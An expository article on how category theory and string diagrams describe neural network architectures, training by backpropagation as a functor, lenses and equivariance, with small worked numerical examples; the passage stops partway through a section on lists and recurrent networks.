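# String diagrams and category theory for specifying what neural networks learn

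## What is described when a neural network is drawn as a diagram?

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine when the output of one becomes the input of the next, and which properties of the whole follow from properties of the parts. String diagrams are its pictorial notation, in which a box stands for a process, a wire stands for a type of data, and joining two wires means feeding one process into another. A neural network is a composite of many simple functions, so it can be drawn this way, and researchers have done so for several purposes. Some of their diagrams describe how a network is wired, while others describe how engineers train it, what the training aims at, or what function results. These diagrams can look almost alike, and mistaking one kind for another causes a good deal of confusion. A network with two weights is enough to illustrate the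 difference.

### A network with two weights

A parametrised function takes adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, as an extra input. In $f(x, w) = wx$, the ordinary input is $x$ and the weight is $w$. Setting $w = 3$ gives the function that triples its input. A neural network is a parametrised function with a great many weights.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses data and restores it. Its first half, the encoder, turns a data point into a shorter code, and its second half, the decoder, turns the code back into a data point. Suppose the data are pairs of numbers and the two numbers in a pair always agree, as in $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. One number is then enough to store a pair. Give the encoder one weight $a$ and the decoder one weight $b$:

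$$\mathrm{enc}_a(x_1, x_2) = a x_1, \qquad \mathrm{dec}_b(z) = (bz, bz).$$

The encoder drops the second number and the decoder writes its result twice. Together they turn $(t, t)$ into $(abt, abt)$, so they restore the data if and only if $ab = 1$.

Training needs a number that measures how far the network is from doing this. That number is the loss, or objective function. Take the squared distance between the restored pair and the original, averaged over the two data points above, and the loss is $L(a, b) = 2(ab - 1)^2$. Gradient descent makes it smaller by repeating one step: compute the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then move each weight a little way downhill. Here the slopes are $4b(ab-1)$ for $a$ and $4a(ab-1)$ for $b$. (In a large network an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together, working backwards from the loss.)

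Training starts at $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, where the loss is 0.5. The slopes are $-1$ and $-2$, so a step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 1.1 and 0.7, and the loss falls to about 0.106. The next step reduces the loss to 0.009. The weights settle near $a = 1.19$ and $b = 0.84$, whose product is 1. If training starts at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ instead, then by symmetry the weights settle near 0.84 and 1.19. Both pairs of weights restore the data perfectly, but they give different encoders.

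### Boxes, wires and the rules for moving them

A category consists of objects, which here are types of data, and morphisms, which here are processes from one type to another. A process $f: A \to B$ and a process $g: B \to C$ compose to $g \circ f$, "first $f$, then $g$", and every type $A$ has a do-nothing process $\mathrm{id}_A$. The definition in Selinger (2009), in *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories*, has just three equations:

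$$\mathrm{id}_B \circ f = f, \qquad f \circ \mathrm{id}_A = f, \qquad (h \circ g) \circ f = h \circ (g \circ f).$$

Sets and functions form a category, and so do data types and programs. A functor $F$ translates one category into another so that translating a chain of processes gives the same result as translating each process and then chaining the translations, $F(g \circ f) = F(g) \circ F(f)$. It also translates the do-nothing process on a type into the do-nothing process on that type's translation.

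Networks also run processes side by side. A monoidal category has a second operation for this: from $f: A \to C$ and $g: B \to D$ it makes $f \otimes g: A \otimes B \to C \otimes D$. For functions, $A \otimes B$ is simply the set of pairs. In a symmetric monoidal category wires may also cross, and crossing the same two wires twice does nothing. The law that ties the two operations together is the interchange law,

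$$(k \otimes h) \circ (g \otimes f) = (k \circ g) \otimes (h \circ f).$$

Running two chains of processes side by side gives the same result as putting the processes side by side first and then chaining the combined processes.

The two-weight autoencoder has this string diagram, which runs from left to right:

```
x1 ────[ ×a ]──── z ────[ ×b ]────●──── first output
                                  │
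                                  └──── second output
x2 ────●
```

The lower wire ends in a dot, which deletes $x_2$. The upper wire passes through two boxes and then splits at a dot, which copies. If $S_a$ means "multiply by $a$", the same diagram in symbols is

$$\mathrm{copy} \circ S_b \circ S_a \circ (\mathrm{id} \otimes \mathrm{delete}).$$

Copying and deleting, each drawn as a dot, are additions to the basic language. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) point out in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* that in a bare symmetric monoidal category, one must use each wire exactly once. The two dots also come with their own equations. For example, copying a wire and then deleting one copy is the same as leaving the wire alone.

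Whether a box may pass through a copying dot depends on what the box contains. Piedeleu and Zanasi give the example of $f(g(x), g(x), y)$, which can be drawn in two ways. In one diagram, $x$ splits and each copy goes through its own $g$. In the other, $g$ runs once and its output splits. For ordinary functions the two agree, although the second is faster if $g$ takes long to compute. If $g$ involves chance, they may not agree, because two separate coin tosses can differ, unlike two copies of one toss. Similarly, in the toy decoder, multiplying by $b$ and then copying equals copying and then multiplying each copy by $b$ only while both boxes hold the same weight. If training may adjust the two boxes separately, the diagram with two boxes describes a different network.

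Suppose a box $f: A \to C$ sits on one wire and a box $g: B \to D$ on another. Either box can be drawn further to the left, which means it acts first. The formula is $(\mathrm{id}_C \otimes g) \circ (f \otimes \mathrm{id}_B)$ if $f$ acts first and $(f \otimes \mathrm{id}_D) \circ (\mathrm{id}_A \otimes g)$ if $g$ does. By the interchange law, the first formula equals $(\mathrm{id}_C \circ f) \otimes (g \circ \mathrm{id}_B)$, which is $f \otimes g$, and the second reduces to $f \otimes g$ in the same way. Sliding a box along its wire past a box on another wire therefore applies an axiom, so redrawing the diagram this way is a step in a proof.

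The same is true of any rearrangement that keeps the connections the same. André Joyal and Ross Street proved a theorem, restated by Selinger, that an equation between two formulas follows from the axioms of symmetric monoidal categories if and only if the formulas' diagrams have the same boxes with the same connections. This is why *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (2016), Brendan Fong's doctoral thesis, treats manipulations of diagrams as proofs and not just as illustrations.

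The theorem covers only equations that hold whatever the boxes contain. For example, multiplying by $a$ and then by $b$ is the same function as multiplying by $b$ and then by $a$, but the two diagrams have their boxes in a different order along one wire, and sliding the boxes can't turn one into the other. This equality comes from a fact about multiplication, so anyone who wants to use it in a diagram has to add it as a rule.

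A commuting diagram is another kind of picture, with types as points and processes as arrows. It commutes if any two paths with the same start and the same end give the same result. For the autoencoder, the diagram is a triangle with two paths from pairs back to pairs. One path follows the encoder to codes and then the decoder back to pairs, and the other is the do-nothing arrow. The triangle commutes on the data when $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)) = x$ for every data point $x$. *DiagrammaticLearning* (2025) builds on the observation that many machine learning problems take the form of fixing an architecture and then searching for weights that make a diagram commute, at least approximately.

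The notation predates its use for neural networks. The physicist Roger Penrose drew operators as boxes and joined their wires wherever a calculation summed over a shared index. Joyal and Street made the notation mathematically rigorous in 1991. Crescenzi's survey thesis, *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), traces the categorical work on machine learning to a 2019 paper by Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras on update rules that compose.

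### One autoencoder, four descriptions

The autoencoder's architecture is drawn as an encoder box followed by a decoder box, each with an extra wire for its weight. The diagram leaves the values of $a$ and $b$ open, but it fixes that the code is a single number and does not depend on $x_2$. Crescenzi describes the category for such diagrams, Para, whose processes are parametrised functions. Composing two processes collects their parameters, so the whole autoencoder takes the pair $(a, b)$. Real architectures are harder to draw this way because their data come in arrays with several axes, such as the height, width and colour of an image. According to *Functor String Diagrams* (2024), ordinary string diagrams cannot express both the separate pieces of data and the way operations act along particular axes.

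A diagram of the training procedure has to show values moving in both directions. Data go forward through the encoder and decoder to the loss, slopes come back through the decoder and encoder, and each box changes its weight on the way. A common model for this is a lens, which pairs a forward map with a backward map. In the definition that Crescenzi adopts, the forward map has type $A \to B$ and the backward map has type $A \times B' \to A'$, where the primed types hold what is passed back. The $A$ in the backward map means that a box needs its original input again, along with what later boxes pass back. In the toy example, the slope for $b$ is $4a(ab-1)$. The factor $a$ is there because the decoder's input was the code $ax_1$, so the output error alone does not determine how to change $b$.

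The objective leaves out the training procedure. For an autoencoder, it is the average distance, over the data, between $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))$ and $x$. In *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks*, Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) keep only the two expressions that training should make equal, and call the resulting equation a task. If absolute distance replaces squared distance in the toy example, the loss and the path of gradient descent change, but the equation $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)) = x$ stays the same.

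One cannot simply attach an objective to each box and compose the pieces, because the best weight for one box can depend on the weight in another. In the toy example, the best encoder weight $a$ is 0.5 when the decoder weight $b$ is frozen at 2, but 0.25 when $b$ is frozen at 4. *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) lists the relation between a training system and its objective among the main challenges for categorical work on the subject.

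That leaves the function found by training. The boxes now have contents, say $a = 1.19$ and $b = 0.84$. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses a functor to separate the wiring from the contents. A string diagram gives the wiring, and the functor assigns to each box the function that the box computes. Because a functor preserves composition, the functions assigned to the boxes determine the function of the entire diagram. The two training runs described earlier share one diagram but have different functors, so nobody could tell from the wiring which run had produced a given autoencoder. The wiring may also be a poor guide because, as Gauderis and colleagues warn, nothing guarantees that the boundaries between a network's layers coincide with units of computation that a person could understand.

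### What universal approximation leaves open

If a network could become any function and training always reached the lowest possible loss, an exact objective would largely determine the result. Fan and colleagues explicitly make both assumptions as an idealisation. They treat networks as universal function approximators that can in principle meet their objectives perfectly, and investigate the view that "tasks determine model behaviour".

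The universal approximation theorem supports the first supposition. A common form of it covers networks with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the units' results. If the fixed function is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous target function on a closed and bounded region, and any positive tolerance, some network of this form with enough units stays within that tolerance of the target everywhere in the region.

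This is an existence result. It gives no method for finding the weights and, in this form, no limit on the number of units needed. It also does not cover inputs outside the region or the usual situation in training, where the target is known only at finitely many points.

Even in the toy example, which is far from universal, weights with zero loss exist but gradient descent can fail to find them. If it starts at $a = b = 0$, both slopes are zero, so the weights never move and the loss stays at 2. If it starts at $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, with the same step size as before, both weights shrink towards zero. Fan and colleagues also encounter a gap between what a network can express and what training finds, in their case with residual connections, which add a network's input to its output. On the idealised view, such a connection should make no difference to what the network can express, yet they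 note that in practice it may make training easier.

Even if training succeeds, zero loss in the toy requires only that $ab = 1$, so infinitely many encoders are possible. Zero loss also does not determine the output for pairs unlike the data. Given $(1, 3)$, the trained toy returns $(1, 1)$, but a model whose encoder reads the second number instead of the first returns $(3, 3)$ and has exactly the same loss on the same data. Two lines of algebra are enough to find everything that the objective leaves undetermined in this example. Nobody can do that algebra for a network of realistic size, so it is hard to say how much one can learn from an exact statement of the objective about the function that training will produce.

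## In what sense is backpropagation a functor?

In general, nobody can find the best weights for each part of a network separately, but a single step of training does divide up. Each part can work out its own change of weight, provided that the part after it passes back the right number, and the result is exactly the step that gradient descent would take on the network as a whole. Backpropagation works this way. Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, turned the observation into a theorem, in which gradient descent is a functor from a category of parametrised functions to a category of update rules. (The preprint dates from 2017 and the published version from 2019.)

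### Why update rules need a fourth ingredient

A supervised learning algorithm learns from pairs of an input and a target. It has a set $P$ of possible parameters, a function $I: P \times A \to B$ that computes an output from a parameter and an input, and an update function $U: P \times A \times B \to P$ that takes the current parameter and a training pair and returns a new parameter. Suppose a second algorithm goes from $B$ to $C$. The two output functions compose directly, but the update functions do not. A training pair for the composite consists of an input in $A$ and a target in $C$. The second algorithm can train on the first one's output and that target, but the first has no target to train on because the data contain no values in $B$.

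Take two layers, $b = pa$ and $c = qb$, with $p = 2$ and $q = 3$. The input $a = 1$ gives $b = 2$ and $c = 6$, and the target for $c$ is 5. The network's output is too high, and increasing $p$ would raise it further. But training the first layer towards 5 as well, with squared error and a step size of 0.1, would increase $p$ from 2 to 2.3, because that layer's output of 2 is below 5.

Fong and colleagues therefore add a request function $r: P \times A \times B \to A$. It takes the same data as the update function and returns a value that the preceding algorithm can use as its target. The quadruple $(P, I, U, r)$ is an update-and-request learner from $A$ to $B$. Let $(Q, J, V, s)$ be another one, from $B$ to $C$. For an input $a$ and a target $t$, write $b = I(p, a)$ for the value that passes between them and $b' = s(q, b, t)$ for the second one's request. The composite then has parameters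 $(p, q)$ and the following three functions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{output:} &\quad J(q, b)\\
\text{update:} &\quad (p, q) \mapsto \big(U(p, a, b'),\; V(q, b, t)\big)\\
\text{request:} &\quad r(p, a, b')
\end{aligned}
$$

The request $b'$ takes the place of the missing target. The formula for $b'$ uses the old value of $q$, even though the same step also replaces $q$.

Update-and-request learners are the processes of a category called Learn, whose types are sets. The do-nothing process has no parameters and returns the incoming target as its request. Two learners count as the same if they differ only in how they label their parameters. Without this convention, composition would not be strictly associative, because $((p, q), n)$ and $(p, (q, n))$ bracket the same three parameters differently. Learners can also run side by side, which makes Learn a symmetric monoidal category.

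### The theorem, and the example worked through

The functor starts from Para, here in the version whose types are Euclidean spaces (lists of real numbers of a fixed length) and whose processes are differentiable parametrised functions. To get from Para to Learn, one chooses a step size $\varepsilon > 0$ and an error function $e(x, y)$, which compares a single output number $x$ with its target $y$. The total error on a training pair is $E_I(p, a, b) = \sum_j e(I(p, a)_j, b_j)$. The theorem requires $e$ to be differentiable. It also requires that, for every fixed $x_0$, the function $y \mapsto \frac{\partial e}{\partial x}(x_0, y)$ be invertible on the real numbers. Then there is a functor from Para to Learn that keeps $P$ and $I$ and adds

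$$U_I(p, a, b) = p - \varepsilon \nabla_p E_I, \qquad r_I(p, a, b) = f_a(\nabla_a E_I).$$

Both formulas use the gradients of the total error at $(p, a, b)$. The function $f_a$ applies the inverse of $y \mapsto \frac{\partial e}{\partial x}(a_i, y)$ to each coordinate $i$. The functor also preserves side-by-side composition, so the result holds however a network is cut into pieces, even if the pieces are not whole layers.

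The update is ordinary gradient descent. The request is the part that needs the invertibility condition. To update correctly, the earlier layer needs a slope, the rate at which the final error changes with its output $b$. But an update-and-request learner accepts only targets, and it gets its slopes by comparing its own output with the target. So the later layer has to pass back a target $y$ that gives the earlier layer the right slope. It finds this target by solving $\frac{\partial e}{\partial x}(b, y) = \text{slope}$ for $y$, and invertibility guarantees exactly one solution. For squared error, $e(x, y) = \frac12(x - y)^2$, the derivative is $x - y$, and the solution is $y = b - \text{slope}$.

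For a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$, the two formulas become

$$U(w, x, y) = w - \varepsilon x (wx - y), \qquad r(w, x, y) = x - w(wx - y).$$

Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The second layer has the training pair $(2, 5)$. Its weight $q$ moves to $3 - 0.1 \cdot 2 \cdot (6 - 5) = 2.8$, and its request is $2 - 3 \cdot (6 - 5) = -1$. The first layer then has the training pair $(1, -1)$. Its weight $p$ moves to $2 - 0.1 \cdot 1 \cdot (2 + 1) = 1.7$, and its request is $1 - 2 \cdot (2 + 1) = -5$.

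```
forward:     1 ──>──[  p = 2   ]──>──  2 ──>──[  q = 3   ]──>── 6
backward:   −5 ──<──[ p -> 1.7 ]──<── −1 ──<──[ q -> 2.8 ]──<── 5
```

Treated as a single function, the network has error $\frac12(qpa - 5)^2$. The slopes are $pa(qpa - 5) = 2$ for $q$, $qa(qpa - 5) = 3$ for $p$ and $qp(qpa - 5) = 6$ for the input. Gradient descent moves $q$ to 2.8 and $p$ to 1.7, and the request is $1 - 6 = -5$. The request between the layers, $-1$, does not appear in the composite, but it also agrees, since the slope of the error with respect to $b$ is 3 and $2 - 3 = -1$. After the step the network returns 4.76, much closer to 5 than before. If the second layer had used its new weight of 2.8 to compute the request, $p$ would have moved to 1.832 instead of the 1.7 given by gradient descent.

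Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input that would have reduced the error. But in this example, feeding $-1$ into the second layer gives $-3$, which is much further from 5 than 6 was. The request changes the input in the right direction but by too much, because its formula has no step size. It is safer to treat $-1$ as an encoding of the slope 3.

The same encoding explains copying dots. Suppose a dot copies a value $a$, and the targets $a_2$ and $a_3$ come back along the two branches. For squared error, the dot's request is $a_2 + a_3 - a$. This differs from $a$ by the sum of $a_2 - a$ and $a_3 - a$, because the slopes along the two branches add. In weight tying, where a network uses one weight in two places, the dot combines the two corrections to that weight into one.

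The theorem does not cover some popular error functions. Cross-entropy, which is often used when outputs are probabilities, has an undefined slope when a prediction is exactly 0 or 1. Predictions normally stay strictly between these values, where the requests exist, so Fong and colleagues regard cross-entropy as very nearly meeting the theorem's conditions.

One detail of the theorem needs a repair. Its version of Para treats two parametrised functions as the same process if any differentiable bijection between their parameter spaces matches them up, but gradient descent can update two such functions differently. For example, the first layer can be written as $(p'/2)a$ with $p' = 4$ instead of $pa$ with $p = 2$. These are the same process by the definition, but the slope for $p'$ is 1.5, so the step takes $p'$ to 3.85, which corresponds to $p = 1.925$ instead of 1.7. One process in Para would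 then have two different update rules. Allowing only bijections that preserve distances, such as reordering the parameters, removes the problem and leaves the composition formulas unchanged. Gradient descent still depends on how the weights are written down as well as on which functions they can produce.

### Passing back a loss

Encoding slopes as targets is one way to give the earlier layer what it needs. Jacobs and Sprunger (2018), in *Neural Nets via Forward State Transformation and Backward Loss Transformation*, pass back the loss itself. Their model comes from the theory of programming languages, where a program carries states forwards and conditions backwards: from a condition on the result, one can work out the condition on the starting state that guarantees it. A neural network $N$ likewise carries an input forwards to an output. In the other direction it turns a loss $L$ on outputs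 into a loss on inputs, simply by composition:

$$N \ll L \;=\; L \circ N.$$

In the two-layer example, the loss $L(c) = \frac12(c - 5)^2$ includes the target. The second layer turns this loss into $\frac12(3b - 5)^2$, and the first turns that into $\frac12(6a - 5)^2$. At the current values all three equal 0.5, because they measure the same final error. The update uses only the derivatives of these losses, and Jacobs and Sprunger call the derivative of a loss its erosion.

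| Value on the wire | Loss at that wire | Slope of the loss | Target or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 6$ | $\frac12(c - 5)^2$ | 1 | 5 |
| $b = 2$ | $\frac12(3b - 5)^2$ | 3 | −1 |
| $a = 1$ | $\frac12(6a - 5)^2$ | 6 | −5 |

In each row, the value minus the slope equals the target or request, so for squared error the slopes and the requests contain the same information. Computing the slopes requires no inversion, however, so they can be used with any differentiable loss.

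Jacobs and Sprunger also use a different functor. Each object in their category combines a number of nodes, a state (the values at those nodes) and a loss. A process from one object to another is a network that carries the first state forwards to the second and the second loss backwards to the first. Backpropagation sends such a network to the same network with updated weights, and it is a functor because updating a composite gives the same result as composing the updated parts. The functor in *Backprop as Functor* produces a rule for training on any pair, whereas this one carries out a single step on a single pair. Jacobs and Sprunger compute one step for a small two-layer network, and their new weights match those in an existing online tutorial, which leaves the additive constants fixed. They cover only one standard kind of layer, composed in sequence.

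### Lenses, and what differentiation has to satisfy

Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, build the whole training step from lenses that pass slopes back. If a lens with maps $f: A \to B$ and $f^*: A \times B' \to A'$ comes before one with maps $g$ and $g^*$, the composite's backward map is

$$(a, c') \mapsto f^*\big(a,\; g^*(f(a), c')\big).$$

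This has the same shape as the rule for composing requests. (Programmers who use lenses to read and edit parts of a data structure usually demand further equations, which make a lens lawful; gradient lenses in general do not obey them.)

For a differentiable function $f$, the backward map is the reverse derivative $R[f]$. It takes a point and an incoming slope and multiplies the slope by the transposed matrix of partial derivatives, $R[f](x, v) = J_f(x)^{\mathsf T} v$. For multiplication, $f(w, x) = wx$, this gives $R[f](w, x, v) = (xv, wv)$. In the two-layer example the slope at the output is 1. The second layer turns it into 2 for $q$ and 3 for $b$, and the first layer turns the 3 into 3 for $p$ and 6 for $a$. The chain rule for reverse derivatives reads

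$$R[g \circ f](a, v) = R[f]\big(a,\; R[g](f(a), v)\big),$$

and its right-hand side is the rule for composing lenses. Sending $f$ to the pair $(f, R[f])$ therefore preserves composition. As Crescenzi points out, this is why the backward pass of a composite is the reverse derivative of its forward pass. The functor involves neither an error function nor a step size, so the invertibility condition drops out.

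This works in a Cartesian reverse differential category. Such a category has pairs, copying, deleting and addition, and it assigns to every process $f: A \to B$ a process $R[f]: A \times B \to A$. The assignment satisfies seven axioms, including the chain rule. Smooth functions between Euclidean spaces are the standard example. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the work, shows that the update step needs only the first five axioms.

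The axioms also hold for Boolean circuits written as polynomials in bits with $1 + 1 = 0$, where addition is exclusive-or and multiplication is "and". Suppose a circuit computes $pa$, where $a$ is the input and $p$ is a stored bit with value 0, and the training pair has input 1 and target 1. The output is 0, so the error is $0 + 1 = 1$. The reverse derivative gives a change of $a \cdot 1 = 1$ for $p$, and adding 1 flips the bit, so the output now matches the target. If the input had been 0, the change would have been 0, which is sensible because $p$ would not have affected the output. The diagram is the same as for neural networks, even though this calculation involves no small steps or limits.

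Every component in that diagram is a parametric lens, a lens with an extra pair of wires on which parameters enter and changes to them leave. The loss takes the target as its parameter. The learning rate closes the diagram on the right by turning the value of the loss into the number that starts the backward pass, which is a constant $-0.1$ in the example. From this number the backward pass computes changes of $-0.2$ for $q$ and $-0.3$ for $p$. The optimiser, the rule that applies the changes, sits on the parameter wires. Its forward map supplies the current weights to the model, and its backward map adds the changes to them, which again gives 2.8 and 1.7.

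In plain gradient descent, the optimiser's forward map passes the weights through unchanged. Nesterov momentum keeps a record $s$ of earlier changes to the weights $p$ and uses the forward map to evaluate the network at the look-ahead point $p + \gamma s$, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. According to Cruttwell and colleagues, programmers usually handle the look-ahead in ad hoc ways, while in a lens it is the forward map. Moving the optimiser from the parameter wires to the input wires gives deep dreaming, which keeps the weights fixed and changes an image until a trained classifier gives it a higher score for a chosen class, such as "cat".

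In the extended version, Cruttwell and colleagues show that optimisers can also be combined in parallel. Generative adversarial networks need this because their training changes one network to lower a loss and another to raise the same loss. Boolean circuits cannot be trained this way, because adding a bit is the same as subtracting it, which makes ascent and descent identical.

Cruttwell and colleagues also wrote a Python library that computes gradients by composing lenses. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a model built with the library had accuracy comparable to that of the same model in Keras, an established deep learning library. This is good evidence that the composed lenses compute the right gradients, but not that the notation leads to better networks, which the researchers did not set out to show.

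### Putting the data and the geometry into the diagram

*Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) places gradient descent in a family of systems that also includes particles joined by springs. Its building block, a smooth adaptive arrangement, consists of a lens, a parameter space, a potential and a response. The potential is a real-valued function that serves as the loss in learning and as potential energy in mechanics. The response turns the gradient of the potential into a step. For gradient descent, it multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. For Newton's method, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, so the method reaches the minimum of a quadratic potential such as $(q - 4)^2$ in one step from any starting point.

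Making the response part of the data also keeps the update consistent when the weight is rescaled to $p' = 2p$. The response rescales from 0.1 to 0.4, so the step takes $p'$ from 4 to $4 - 0.4 \cdot 1.5 = 3.4$. This corresponds to $p = 1.7$, the same result as updating $p$ directly.

Some ordinary parts of training correspond to choices of potential. For example, adding $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert q \rVert^2$ to the potential, where $q$ is the vector of all the weights, makes the update first multiply every weight by $1 - \eta\gamma$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small.

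The source of the training data also becomes a component, which Spivak calls an environment. At each step it supplies an input and a label, and it receives the slopes of the loss with respect to both. For example, with squared error, if the label is 5 and the prediction is 6, the slope for the label is $-1$, and the environment can use it to recover the prediction. A fixed dataset is an environment that ignores these slopes. Other environments can use them to choose the next example based on how the network is doing. The network, loss and environment together need no further input, so the diagram now describes a whole training run as a system that moves from one state to the next.

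The same diagram can give different dynamics, depending on which functor one applies. Spivak defines two functors from arrangements to systems that run in discrete steps. One stores only positions and gives gradient descent, while the other also stores momentum. Applied to the same chain of particles, the first produces a discrete heat equation and the second a discrete wave equation. The difference also appears with a single weight. Suppose that in both cases the wiring is the same, the potential is $\frac12 q^2$, the response is 0.1, and the weight starts at $q = 1$ without momentum. Under the first functor, $q$ takes the values 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, settling towards the minimum at 0. Under the second, it takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.71, 0.449, 0.143 and then $-0.177$, passing through the minimum and continuing to oscillate around it.

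Spivak's work has accompanying software, but it has been checked less than the Python library was. The language model Claude wrote all of the software from the paper's definitions. Its tests reproduce the paper's four examples, but Spivak notes that he has not independently audited the code.

### Convergence and the resulting function

The functor theorem holds for every positive step size, including those that make the error grow. In the two-layer example with a step size of 1, the weights $(p, q)$ go from $(2, 3)$ to $(-1, 1)$ and then to $(5, -5)$, while the error rises from 0.5 to 18 and then to 450. Each step is still the correct composite of the two layers' own steps. The proof does not use the fact that $\varepsilon$ is positive, so gradient ascent composes in the same way as descent.

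The definition of Learn is even more permissive, since it allows an update function that ignores the data and returns the old parameter. Fong and colleagues hope that an update brings the output closer to the target, but they do not require it, and they place no condition on where repeated updates lead. They suggest that the equations for lawful lenses might help to single out structures that "learn well", but do not work this out.

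Cruttwell and colleagues describe repeated updates as a path through parameter space that depends on the dataset. The path also depends on the starting weights, so training can converge to different functions even with the same data and update rule. Consider a network that computes $wa + d$, with weights $w$ and $d$, trained on the single pair $(1, 5)$ with squared error and a step size of 0.1. If both weights start at 0, they receive equal updates and approach 2.5. If $w$ starts at 5 and $d$ at 0, the error is already zero and neither weight changes. Both networks return 5 for the input 1, but for the input 2 the first returns 7.5 and the second 10.

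## What can category theory require of an architecture?

The data and the update rule don't determine which function a network learns, but the choice of architecture can rule out some functions before training begins. Engineers tend to describe an architecture either by the operations a computer carries out or by a constraint the network must satisfy, such as that shifting an image shifts the output by the same amount. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that no existing theory connects the two kinds of description well enough, and they propose using category theory to connect them. Their proposal extends geometric deep learning, in which researchers start from the symmetries of the data and work out which layers respect them.

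### A linear map that commutes with a swap

Take a linear map on two inputs, with four weights:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (a x_1 + b x_2,\; c x_1 + d x_2).$$

Suppose the inputs are two pixels, and exchanging them should simply exchange the outputs. This is a case of equivariance, which means that transforming the input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then transforming the output. Swapping first gives $(a x_2 + b x_1,\, c x_2 + d x_1)$. Swapping afterwards gives $(c x_1 + d x_2,\, a x_1 + b x_2)$. The two agree for all inputs exactly when $c = b$ and $d = a$, so the matrix is

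$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix},$$

and two free weights remain out of four. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, for example, the map sends $(3, 5)$ to $(11, 13)$ and $(5, 3)$ to $(13, 11)$.

The property holds for every $a$ and $b$, so it holds at the random starting weights and throughout training, and nobody needs to test the trained network for it. But it also holds for $a = b = 0$, which gives the zero map, a useless map for almost any purpose.

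By contrast, the autoencoder's equation, $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)) = x$, fails for most weights, including zero, and training has to reach $ab = 1$ to make it true. Whether an equation has to be learned depends partly on how one writes the network. If the decoder used $1/a$ as its weight instead of a separate $b$, the toy autoencoder would restore its data for every nonzero $a$ without training.

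A constraint that holds for all weights can determine outputs that the training data do not. If we train the four-weight map on a single pair, with input $(1, 0)$ and target $(2, 1)$, gradient descent brings $a$ to 2 and $c$ to 1. But $b$ and $d$ are multiplied by zero, so their gradients are zero, and the output for $(0, 1)$ depends only on their initial values. In the two-weight version, the same pair determines $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, so the output for $(0, 1)$ must be $(1, 2)$.

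This helps only if the correct function has the symmetry. Suppose the correct function returns the first number twice, so $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ gives $(0, 0)$. The two-weight map can't represent this function. Its squared error on these inputs is smallest when $a = b = \frac12$, which gives $(\frac12, \frac12)$ for both, and longer training can't reduce the error further.

For $n$ pixels in a ring, equivariance under shifts reduces $n^2$ weights to $n$, because each row of the matrix must be the row above it moved along by one place. Gavranović and colleagues identify this as the pattern of a convolutional layer, the standard building block for images. (Convolutional layers in practice usually also set the weights between distant pixels to zero, which equivariance does not imply.)

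### The swap in categorical terms

Monads let us state the same constraint without mentioning pixels or matrices. A monad on sets consists of a functor $M$ from sets to sets and two families of functions, $\eta: X \to M(X)$ and $\mu: M(M(X)) \to M(X)$, which are compatible with every function between sets. Intuitively, $M$ adds a layer of structure, $\eta$ adds a trivial layer and $\mu$ merges two layers into one. The laws are that adding a trivial layer and then merging it changes nothing, and that merging three layers into one gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is merged first.

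A group $G$ is a collection of transformations that contains the do-nothing transformation $e$, the composite of any two members, and the inverse of each member. Every group gives a monad with $M(X) = G \times X$, whose elements pair a transformation with an element of $X$ for it to act on. The monad's maps are $\eta(x) = (e, x)$ and $\mu(g, h, x) = (gh, x)$. In the example, $G$ has two members, $e$ and the swap $s$, with $ss = e$.

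The monad does not determine what $s$ does to a pair of pixels. An algebra for the monad supplies this. It is a set $A$ with a function $\alpha: M(A) \to A$ that obeys $\alpha \circ \eta = \mathrm{id}$ and $\alpha \circ \mu = \alpha \circ M(\alpha)$. If $g \cdot x$ stands for $\alpha(g, x)$, these equations become

$$e \cdot x = x, \qquad (gh) \cdot x = g \cdot (h \cdot x),$$

the usual definition of a group action. For pixels, $s \cdot (x_1, x_2) = (x_2, x_1)$, and the second equation includes the fact that swapping twice does nothing.

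An algebra homomorphism from $(A, \alpha)$ to $(B, \beta)$ is a function $f: A \to B$ that makes this diagram commute:

```
M(A) ────  M(f)  ────> M(B)
  │                      │
  α                      β
  ↓                      ↓
  A  ────    f   ────>   B
```

For a group action, the path through the upper right corner of the diagram applies $f$ and then the transformation $g$, while the other path applies $g$ first. The diagram commutes when $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$, which means that $f$ is equivariant.

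Two such squares placed side by side form a larger commuting square, so a composite of homomorphisms is again a homomorphism. A network built from any number of equivariant layers is therefore equivariant. Applying one fixed nonlinear function to every pixel also commutes with the swap. Adding a constant to each pixel commutes with it only if the constants are equal, so one layer with unequal constants can break the equivariance of the whole network.

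### Lists, recurrent networks and shared weights

Group transformations are reversible, but many useful computations are not. For instance, a program that finds the shortest path through a road network discards the longer paths. Gavranović and colleagues therefore don't require the transformations to form a group, but they still require the square to commute.

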